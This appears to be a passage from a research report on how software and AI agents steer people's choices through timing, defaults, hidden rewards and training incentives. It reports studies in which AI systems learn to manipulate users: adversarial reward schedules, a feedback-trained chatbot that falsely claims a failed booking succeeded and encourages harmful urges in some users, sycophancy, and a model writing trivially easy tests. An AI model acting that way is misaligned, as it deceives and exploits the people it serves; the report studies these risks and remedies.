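The odds ratio divides one group's odds of vaccination by the other's, which makes it easier to compare places with very different starting levels. The two Covid-19 results have similar odds ratios, although one comes from people who mostly went unvaccinated during the study and the other from people who nearly all got the vaccine. In Sweden, the extra 2 percentage points equal about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

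The two groups in the Swedish comparison differed in more than booking. The letter ran to about 260 words and the text message to 24, and the groups became eligible a week apart. *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?* warns that people in Italy are unusually tolerant of changed defaults, so the Italian result may not carry over to countries where more people distrust vaccines.

A real appointment seems to matter more than the suggestion of one. In *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders on Receipt*, Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) sent some of 11,188 patients a text saying that a flu shot had been "reserved for you". More of these patients got vaccinated than those who received no message, but the difference between them and patients who received a text with other wording was not statistically significant. The trial did not include booked appointments,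 so the comparison is only indirect.

A calendar agent could do the same for a dental check-up, a gym session or a meeting with an insurance salesman. Vaccination is probably a favourable case because many people already mean to do it, as with pension saving, while few mean to meet an insurance salesman. An agent could still make that meeting harder to avoid by choosing a slot with a cancellation fee. The Swedish letters, by contrast, let people cancel freely and book again later.

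Appointments made this way also often go unused. In Chapman's trial, 84% of the patients with a booked appointment didn't come in for the vaccine. If many people's agents booked slots just in case their users wanted to go, clinics and restaurants would have to deal with the no-shows.

The hour of an appointment can also affect the care of someone who keeps it. Infection Control Today's *Flu Vaccination Rates in Clinics Drop as Day Progresses* reports that researchers at Penn Medicine found a significant decline in flu vaccinations over the clinic day. The researchers suggest that clinicians have less time to discuss the vaccine later on. Patients who come late may differ from those who come early, so the hour may not explain the whole decline. But an agent that moved Nadia's check-up from morning to late afternoon to let her sleep in could also change the care she got, without anyone having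 considered that effect.

### Drivers who were about to stop

At 7:13 a.m. on New Year's Day 2016, Josh Streeter, an Uber driver in Florida, began to log off. Uber told him in a message that he was $10 away from $330 in net earnings and asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline. The journalist Noam Scheiber reported this in a 2017 article on how Uber influences its drivers.

The message's effect depended on its timing. Streeter would have cared little about it three hours earlier, but it arrived at 7:13, just as he was deciding to stop. The target seems arbitrary, and software can always choose a figure slightly above what someone has already earned.

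The effect of the screen's design is harder to judge. Uber highlighted the "Keep driving" button but put "Go offline" first. *How Uber Uses Innovative Management Tactics to Incentivize Its Drivers* (Truth on the Market, 2017) argues that nobody knows whether either feature affected which button drivers pressed.

Scheiber also described forward dispatch, which Uber and Lyft used to send drivers their next trip before the current one had ended. This shortens passengers' waits and may reduce drivers' unpaid time between trips. It also removes the pause in which a driver might have decided to go home, much as autoplay removes the pause between episodes. Because it does this without a message, forward dispatch is a clearer case of influence without words than the earnings target.

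Uber told Scheiber that drivers can stop at the tap of a button and that the decision to drive is entirely theirs. That is a fair answer to the charge that Uber forces people to work, but it doesn't settle whether the timing of its prompts leads them to work longer than they had planned. Similarly, an override button on a thermostat doesn't show that people like the temperature.

A micro-randomised trial could measure this. Each time a driver tried to log off, the app would randomly show or withhold the message, then record how many minutes they drove afterwards. To learn whether drivers were better off, researchers would also have to ask them the next day whether they were glad they had continued.

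### Moments of need and moments of low resistance

A "good moment" can mean a time when a person needs something or a time when she is unlikely to refuse. Designers of health apps already make some of these distinctions. Egon Dejonckheere, on the website of the research platform m-Path, separates vulnerability, opportunity and receptivity. Roughly, vulnerability means that someone is at risk, opportunity means that a change is possible, and receptivity means that she can take in and use support.

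Receptivity can look like low resistance, but a receptive person is rested and free enough to consider a suggestion and turn it down, while an exhausted person may accept it because refusing takes effort. An agent that waits until someone is rested and free respects her judgement. If it instead waits until she is too tired to exercise that judgement, it takes advantage of her, and on Susser and colleagues' account its operator could be manipulating her.

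People often most need help when they are easiest to sway. Gullapalli and colleagues describe systems that use sensors to detect stress or craving and offer smokers support when they are most likely to light up. A cigarette shop would want to reach them at the same moments, though in this case anyone who read the messages could tell the offer of support from the sales pitch.

When the message stays the same, it is much harder to tell whether an agent timed it to help someone or to exploit them. Suppose that at half past eight Nadia's agent sometimes offers to order her dinner. One version of the agent makes the offer when she hasn't eaten, and another when she is too tired to compare prices. On most late working days she is both hungry and tired, so the logs of both versions show the same offer at the same time and the same "yes".

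The versions behave differently on evenings when she is hungry or tired but not both. Only the first makes the offer when she is hungry but wide awake, and only the second does when she has eaten with a friend and comes home exhausted. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what information the agent had about her whenever it could have made an offer, including the times it made none, which a log of sent messages omits.

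The second version could also arise by accident, if a developer rewarded the software for accepted offers and people accepted many of them on evenings when they were tired. A different reward can reduce this risk. Lee and colleagues rewarded their system for the steps participants took over the next 24 hours rather than for taps on the notification, so its timing was based on something closer to what the participants had signed up for.

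## An experiment in which software steered choices through rewards alone

The Fitbit system learned which prompts worked by trying them on its own users for weeks. Software can also be trained on simulated people, so that it is already good at influencing real people when it is first used on them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with a system that could not send messages. In their main test, it could only decide when pressing a button would earn a cent. The evidence in this area comes from games, most of them played online for small sums, and from learning systems much simpler than the AI agents of 2026, but it is still the clearest demonstration that software can learn to steer individuals without words.

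### Practising on a simulated person

The method has three stages:

1. Researchers record people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They train a neural network on the records to predict each person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards.
2. A second system practises on that network, which stands in for a person. It decides what the simulated person gets and scores a point whenever she does what the researchers want. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most points in a whole session. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning.
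3. The second system meets real people. The first network now only follows each person's choices and passes on an updated summary of them, which the steering system uses to decide what she gets next.

In the first stage, training minimises

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made. If it gave her choice an 80% chance, that choice adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gave her choice a 10% chance, it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

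Training the software on real people would have taken far too long. The method also needs no records of anyone being steered, because the network that imitates people learns from their ordinary behaviour. A company that logs how people use its product may therefore already have the data it needs for the first stage. The network can be small. The one used in the main task had only ten units, according to the supplement to Dezfouli and colleagues' paper.

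### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

In the main task, a person chooses 100 times between two square buttons on a screen. After each press she sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. She never learns what the other button would have paid.

Before each press, the system decides whether to put a reward behind one button, both or neither. It tries to get her to press one of them, the target, as often as possible. The researchers required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, because otherwise it could easily succeed by rewarding the target every time and the other button never. Once a button has had its 25 rewards, the program assigns it no more. If a button has as many rewards left as there are presses left, the program puts a reward behind it on every remaining press.

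This rule applies to the rewards the system assigns, but people respond to the rewards they find. The number a person can expect to find behind the other button is

r₁ × q₁ + r₂ × q₂ + … + r₁₀₀ × q₁₀₀

where r is 1 if that button has a reward on a given press and 0 if not, and q is the chance that she presses it. If the system assigns all 25 rewards when she has a 50% chance of pressing the other button, she will find about 12. If it waits for moments when the chance is 15%, she will find about 4 and conclude that the button hardly ever pays.

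Here is an invented sequence of seven presses, with A as the target:

| Press | Predicted chance of A | Reward behind | She presses | She sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | A | Smiley |
| 2 | 70% | A | A | Smiley |
| 3 | 85% | B | A | Sad face |
| 4 | 75% | B | A | Sad face |
| 5 | 60% | Neither | B | Sad face |
| 6 | 70% | A | A | Smiley |
| 7 | 80% | B | A | Sad face |

Each button had three rewards, but she was rewarded on half of her six presses of A and never for pressing B. She could have doubled her winnings by choosing B on the third, fourth and seventh presses, but the screen didn't show this.

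Dezfouli and colleagues trained the first network on data from 484 people, then tested the steering system on 157 others, who pressed the target button 70% of the time on average. The baseline is the 50% expected from someone with no preference between the buttons, because the study had no control group with randomly placed rewards. The system had reached 76.4% against the simulated person, so the imitation was good but not perfect.

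To see how the system worked, the researchers watched it play against the simulated person. It usually rewarded presses of the target button steadily at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without discouraging her much. If she tried the other button, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring her back. One simulated person tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded press of the other button, so the system placed the other button's rewards on those next turns, when she would miss them.

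The steering depended on the right model of the person. The researchers also trained a version on Q-learning, a standard model of a decision-maker who keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. That version got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network that imitated people chose it only 58.1% of the time. The version trained on human data did even worse against Q-learners, at 55.2%. An agent with a poor model of Nadia would probably have little success steering her this way. But the system had never seen any of the 157 people before they started, so a model built from other people's behaviour was good enough.

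### Provoking mistakes and building trust

In another task, the system controlled only the order of images. People saw 350 images and had to press the space bar for a common one, which appeared 90% of the time, and not press it for a rare one. The researchers trained the network on data from 770 people, and the steering system learned when to show the rare images. It received no information about how each person was doing.

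The 139 people who got the system's order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare images appeared at random. The system showed more of the rare images towards the end, when people tend to slip, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. The effect was small, about two extra mistakes in 350 images, but the system produced it without changing any image or adapting to individuals. The analysis also left out people who made 32 or more mistakes, who may have been the least attentive.

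The last task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give any number of them to the system. The amount she gave tripled, and the system returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. After training the network on data from 232 people who had received random returns, the researchers built two steering systems, one trained to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

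The first system returned a lot in early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It played against 209 people and earned significantly more than random returns did. The fair system played against 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the first system or random returns did.

The fair system also had to influence people. If a person hands over 10 of her 20 units, they triple to 30, and a return of 10 leaves both players with 20. But if she hands over only 4, she keeps 16 and the system gets 12, so no return can make them equal. The system therefore began by returning a lot to cautious people, which encouraged them to hand over more. The selfish system did the same, for a different reason. Someone who watched only the first few rounds could easily have mistaken one system for the other.

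### A competition to steer the same choices

The two-button task and the data from the 484 people came from a competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition, which was meant to test whether using mathematical models of choice, an approach the paper called choice engineering, steers people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, with the same order of rewards for everyone, or a program that adapted to each person's choices. Both kinds of entry had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each button.

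About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy that rule, too many to try them all. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, Q-learners chose the target 55% of the time when its rewards came first and the other button's came last. A fixed schedule designed for Q-learners raised this to 64%, and an adaptive one raised it to 70%. Schedules designed for a different model of choice reached only 53% and 52%.

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the adaptive program that won in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Two of them wrote its rule by hand, on the theory that people like regularity, and used no neural network or mathematical model of choice. The program at first rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the rewards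 become more frequent again. If the person tries the other button, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. The program assigns the other button's rewards when she seems committed to the target, and puts any that remain at the end.

The 262 people who played against two nearly identical versions of this program chose the target 69.8% of the time. The trained system achieved almost exactly the same rate with different people, so steering someone in this task did not require machine learning. The advantage of training is that nobody has to think of the tactic, and the same training method found usable tactics in three quite different tasks.

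Fixed schedules, which ignored how the individual responded, did surprisingly well. One of the winners writes in *Behind RaCaS* that the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from the best in the competition. The adaptive program beat the top fixed schedule by roughly 5 percentage points. A fixed schedule could therefore produce about three-quarters of the adaptive program's shift away from an even split, and adapting to each person added the rest.

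*Beyond intuition* (2025), the organisers' own paper from Hebrew University, reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines past averages, trends, inertia and exploration, and that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition. This result probably covers only fixed schedules, since the handwritten adaptive program beat every other entry. Even so, the two accounts differ on how clearly the model beat the best intuitive schedule.

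Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.16 for their program and contrast it with the tiny average effect of fixed nudges after correction for publication bias. The contrast is misleading because their figure measures how far choices departed from an even split between two buttons, when people had no reason to prefer either one, while nudge trials typically compare two groups making choices they may already care about.

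The steering also cost people money. Those paired with the program won about 25 cents, no more than they would have won by pressing at random. People who divided their presses fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The researchers didn't randomise how evenly people divided their presses, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the more adventurous players and the rest, but it fits the way the program hid rewards.

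The winners can't be certain that people liked the pattern for its own sake. People may have wanted predictability or a feeling of control, or disliked risk. They also found fewer rewards behind the other button, which was a sensible reason to avoid it. According to *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tested the team's fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so people can evidently be influenced by a system they feel they understand.

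### Moving a plate instead of paying a cent

Rewards are only one way to influence someone through actions. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent to influence a human partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players shared a small kitchen, where they put tomatoes or onions in a pot, waited for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and delivered it. Each could move, stand still, or pick things up and put them down, but the agent had no way to speak.

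The agent learned entirely from recordings of people playing with each other. In one test, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near her and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped the onion she was carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup.

No one in the recordings had used this trick, but the recordings did include people putting plates down on counters, sometimes by mistake, and people picking up plates that happened to be nearby. The training method, offline reinforcement learning, can combine parts of different recordings into a sequence that occurred in none of them. An agent could therefore learn to influence people even if a check of its training data found no examples of manipulation.

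In another test, tomato soups counted double, and the agent blocked its partner when she headed for the onions. Once she seemed to be going for tomatoes, it stopped blocking her and went back to its own work. To decide when to block her, the agent kept an estimate of her strategy based on her recent moves. It scored better than a version that had the same history but no separate training in estimating her strategy.

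The researchers checked whether the agent was simply better at cooking. They paired it and each alternative with a program that always picked up onions and could not be influenced. All of them scored about the same, which suggests that the agent's advantage with people came from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues also point out that pairs scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, since the pots start empty and people get better with practice.

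Only ten people took part in the evaluation, playing 30 games for each kitchen and method, so the study is too small to show how many people would respond to a plate or a blocked path. The kitchen still resembles a home more closely than two buttons do. The plate made one action easier. An agent in a home might do the same by leaving a robot vacuum's charging dock clear but a games console unplugged. Blocking the onions took an option away, which is more than a nudge.

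### Helping groups and limiting options

More recent experiments have used similar methods to help people. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed the same three stages with groups of four. In each round, a system divided money from a shared pool among the players, who could keep it or return some. Returned money grew by 40%, so the group did best if people continued to return it, but each player was tempted to keep everything.

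The researchers trained networks to imitate players, and trained a second system to make a group of these simulated players as rich as possible. With 40 real groups, the second system produced about 150% more money for the players than the best of three fixed rules. It often cut people off, but usually only for a short time, whereas the rule that paid people in proportion to what they had returned tended to shut them out for good. Koster and colleagues then studied the system's behavior and wrote a simpler rule they could explain. This rule worked about as well, and players liked it better.

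*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier DeepMind experiment in which a trained system changed who played with whom in a group game by recommending that players make or break links with each other. By the end of the game, people cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed. A calendar agent that decides whom someone meets has a loosely similar influence.

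Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, steered people by limiting their options. In their game, players fight a spreading wildfire by choosing which burning tile to tackle next. An AI system scores each option from 0 to 1, and a player may choose an option only if

score + w ≥ best score − ε

where w is a small random boost and ε sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose the three best tiles score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. Ignoring the boost, an ε of 0.2 leaves her the first two. An ε of 1 leaves every tile open, and an ε of 0 leaves only the best one. The researchers developed a learning method to find the ε that gave people the highest scores.

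In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. Those with the system's help scored about 30% higher than those without it, and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone, so their own judgement still helped. The game faded the tiles the system had closed off, so players could see which choices it had removed. Nadia's grocery agent, by contrast, narrowed forty coffees to one without showing her the others.

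### From two buttons to a home

The two-button result probably overstates how easily software could change something Nadia cares about. Each press was worth at most a cent, on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents, so people had little reason to think hard about their strategy. They also had no prior experience with either button, whereas Nadia already knows how she likes her coffee and how she feels after too little sleep. An agent would have to work against that knowledge.

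The steering system also controlled everything people could learn about the buttons. In a home, most consequences of a person's choices come from sources the agent doesn't control. An agent can turn on warm lamps when Nadia heads for bed early, but it can't stop her from feeling tired the next day or a friend from recommending a different coffee. She can also ask what the alternatives are. The closest real-world equivalent is a shopping or booking agent that people rely on so heavily that they never see the options it leaves out.

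An agent would learn slowly about any one of Nadia's habits from her records alone. Someone can press a button 100 times in a few minutes, but 100 bedtimes take more than three months, during which the seasons change and Nadia might change jobs. A company could get around this by training the agent on other households, as the researchers did with other players. It could collect 100,000 bedtimes every night from as many homes.

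In other ways, the task limited the system. A home agent wouldn't normally have to reward two options equally, so it could make the target option more pleasant every time. It could also combine rewards with defaults, timing and physical conditions. None of these experiments tested such a combination, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or whether people would start to notice. The researchers chose every target, but a home agent could acquire one through training without anyone intending it.

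The software steered choices even though it had to assign 25 rewards to each button, so an inspector can't rule out steering by counting rewards. Suppose a grocer promises to offer discounts on two coffee brands equally often, and Nadia's agent decides when she gets each offer. It could offer one brand's discount when she is about to run out and the other's when her cupboard is full. She would soon learn to buy the first brand. An inspector who counted the discounts would find the same number for each brand and might conclude that the agent had treated them alike. As with the evening dinner offers, the inspector would also need a record of the information the agent had at the time.

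## How training could teach an agent to steer people unasked

In the two-button task, the researchers told the software which button to favour. A home agent could learn to steer people without anyone choosing a target, if its developer rewards it for something people do and changing people in some way makes them do it more. The evidence for this comes from mathematical arguments, experiments with simulated users, and two companies' reports on chatbots with real users, not from agents that run homes.

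### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximise its reward summed over H days:

total reward = r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(u_H, a_H), where u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t)

Here a_t is what the agent does on day t, and u_t is the user that day, including her tastes and habits. The function r gives the day's reward, f describes how the day's action changes the user by the next day, and H is the horizon. The formula does not distinguish between reward from serving Nadia and reward from changing her.

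Suppose the reward is the number of minutes she watches. If the agent respects her habit, it plays one episode of her usual series and she watches for 30 minutes every evening. It could instead reshape the habit by starting a series full of cliffhangers. She doesn't much like it at first and watches for 25 minutes, but she gets hooked and watches for 45 minutes every evening after that. Respecting the habit earns more on the first day, 30 to 25, but reshaping it is ahead after two days, 70 to 60. Over ten days, respecting the habit earns 10 × 30 = 300, while reshaping it earns 25 + 9 × 45 = 430.

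Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, which in this example is using cliffhangers, so the agent can learn to do this without any idea of manipulation. Nadia might come to love the new series, but the reward would be the same if she hated what it did to her evenings.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a more general version. Suppose an agent can permanently change a person's preferences and earn a higher average reward from her afterwards. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal strategy involves influencing her. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives 100 points for each one after that. With any horizon longer than two steps, the system earns the most by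 converting him.

### Incentives that a training method can hide

An agent may have an incentive to change people but never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden and shows that changing the training method can reveal it.

One of their tests was a simple game in which a system could invest on each turn. Investing lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next turn. The researchers trained the system only on its immediate reward, so it should never have invested, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

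They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had been investing were collecting the benefits when the method compared scores, so they tended to survive. In large populations, the systems often learned to invest. Q-learning, a simpler method, went wrong even without this selection. In three of five runs it invested 80% to 90% of the time, because it usually repeated its last move and so attributed the benefits of the previous day's investment to the current one.

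Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news recommender, in which showing people a topic makes them more interested in it and people come back more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. When compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed interests more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the incentive to change them. The result shows that a training method can increase these changes, but it doesn't show that real readers behave this way, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation.

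They tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the systems among copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. This mostly worked in the simple games but not in the news recommender.

A company could reproduce the problem without population-based training. Suppose it gives several versions of a home agent to different households for a month and keeps the version that people use most. Even if each version learned only from same-day rewards, the comparison favours any version that happened to make its users more dependent on it.

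### A simulated recommender that moved its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined what the simulated users would have thought of the change in their tastes. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130°. Users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

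The researchers trained one recommender on immediate engagement and another on long-term engagement. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-term one 5.71. When the researchers scored the items users had chosen by those users' original tastes, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. Long-term training made users more engaged, but with items they would originally have found worthless.

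Even the short-term recommender shifted people's tastes, though less. The researchers chose a set-up in which a long-term system would act on its incentive, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. The field experiments on feeds studied real people, but they didn't test whether a recommender had learned to change users because doing so increased its reward.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

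Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

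In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged the urges. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. If a home agent learned to exploit one household in fifty, the average across all homes could also fail to show the problem.

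The usual safeguards did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out conversations it judged harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying but talked more users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

These chatbots used words, and most learned to get a better rating within one or two turns rather than to change anyone over weeks. They came closest to changing users in a task where simulated users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

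In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that people add to about 0.1% of replies. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version got 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation.

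This chatbot had learned a trick for getting hearts, and the study didn't measure whether its users changed. But Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They suggest training on retention itself. That would reward the chatbot for what people do days later, so changing them could start to increase its reward. They also warn that retention is hard to predict from particular replies, so a chatbot might be slow to learn what affects retention.

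According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 led ChatGPT to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks that one of the update's several changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably contributed. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the people in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Such a trial is a poor check on a model trained to win users' approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

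### What nobody seems to have tested

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether an AI agent learns to change people in a simulated home, calendar or shop. The simulated homes in *SMH-Bench* have no residents. *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark of 600 episodes, models how devices gradually change temperature and humidity, and can speed up time to check scheduled actions. Its published description covers how well agents understand requests, control devices and schedule actions, but doesn't mention residents who form habits. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses simulated shops to test whether a shop's incentives steer the agent away from the best product for its user, whose preferences stay fixed.

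Researchers could adapt some of these tools by giving simulated homes residents whose habits respond to the lamps and the television. A simulated home could then run the ten-day comparison from Nadia's example. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a user will react to the next item in a feed, built by starting with 636 million recorded reactions from 2.5 million users. Such a model could make the simulated residents more realistic. A simulator like this could help a developer find out, before releasing an agent, whether it changes people. But the agent could also use the simulator to practise steering, as the two-button software did.

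### Rewarding only the near future

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. An agent rewarded only for today's minutes would leave Nadia's habit alone, because 30 minutes is more than 25. But it also could not learn to do anything useful whose benefits take time to appear. If she wanted to go to bed earlier, the first few nights might be unpleasant, and an agent that counted only today's satisfaction would give up on the first night.

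Short horizons can also encourage a system to influence people, and no single horizon removes every incentive to do so. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes people trust the site less next week, so only a system that takes next week's results into account has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

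*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to keep some foresight without rewarding the agent for later results. It trains the agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later, made without seeing what the action led to. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass, but the new method did not.

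The overseer of Nadia's agent would have to decide whether starting the cliffhanger series was a good idea without seeing how long she watched on later evenings. If the overseer's approval depended on those minutes, the incentive would return. The agent would also miss good plans that the overseer didn't understand, and it could still learn actions that only look good at the time, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

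### Penalising change

Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but charges it for changing people:

score = total reward − λ × D

D is the distance between the user's preferences under the agent and what they would have been under a reference policy, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. In Nadia's example, reshaping her habit gains the agent 130 minutes over ten days, so a one-time penalty of 200 would prevent it. Over a hundred days the gain is 1,480 minutes, and the same penalty would be too small. A penalty of more than 15 for each day the change lasts would prevent it over any number of days.

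*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step. An agent can't outweigh a cap by earning more reward. But someone still has to measure preferences and choose the limits and the reference policy.

Carroll and colleagues tested a version of the penalty in their 2022 simulation. They gave the long-term recommender extra reward for items that users would also have valued with their starting tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The score based on starting tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

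The method also has to predict how people will change. When the researchers used a model trained on past sessions, it ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the unpenalised ones would do. For one of them, the predicted total across the three measures was 7.17, and the true total was 3.36. A penalty may also discourage good changes. Nadia might be glad if her agent introduced her to jazz, but the agent would get no credit for it if judged by her old tastes.

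### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed calculating an agent's reward as if its actions had no effect on the user's preferences. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent could take the long path for 1 point, or push the person into a river and take the short path for 10. Their objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

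This objective would score the cliffhanger series as if Nadia's tastes never changed, counting 25 minutes of viewing on each of the ten days. That total of 250 minutes is less than the 300 from respecting her habit, so the agent would respect it. Unlike a penalty, this method gives the agent no reason to keep her tastes from changing. If a friend got her hooked on the new series, the agent would start playing it, just as the agent in the illustration takes the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

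The researchers tested the idea in the toy news recommender from 2020. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. An agent with no incentive to change Nadia can still change her, so the method is safe only if her preferences are unlikely to go wrong by accident.

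It also needs an estimate of what her preferences would have been otherwise. Experiments alone generally can't supply that estimate over more than one step, so developers would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### Which preferences should count

Any remedy that compares Nadia with another version of herself requires choosing which version matters. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that there may be no neutral way to choose. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against what Alice wanted at the other time.

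The paper compares eight objectives that a developer might choose, and finds a problem with each:

| Objective | What the agent tries to achieve | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval of each action by the person as she is at that moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Approval of everything by the person she ends up as | Almost any change is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
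| Initial reward | Approval of everything by the person she was at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the person she would have become without the agent | It gives up on helping her develop better preferences than those |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with her preferences developing as they would have without the agent | There may be little the agent can do |
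| Myopic reward | Approval of the current action only | It allows clickbait and rules out useful plans |
| Privileged reward | Approval according to one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no version of her considers worse than having no agent | Often the agent can only do nothing |

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the agent won't steer them. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he became one. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after the experience made him dislike it.

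More data about people wouldn't settle the matter, because the disagreement remains even when the paper assumes that the agent knows exactly what every version of the person wants. The paper also points out that the same mathematics can describe a man whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist or a change that most people would welcome. The two cases differ in their stories, which the formula leaves out.

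This objection is weaker when the different versions of a person agree. Nadia would probably want the heating to work at both the start and the end of the winter, so an agent can serve both versions of her. Carroll and colleagues add that people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

The cliffhanger series is a harder case. Nadia might have refused if the agent had told her on the first evening that she would soon be watching for 45 minutes a night, but by the tenth evening she might be annoyed if it stopped. A developer who surveys current users would learn only her later opinion, which the agent helped to form.

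## Shopping and web agents: choosing and designing options for people

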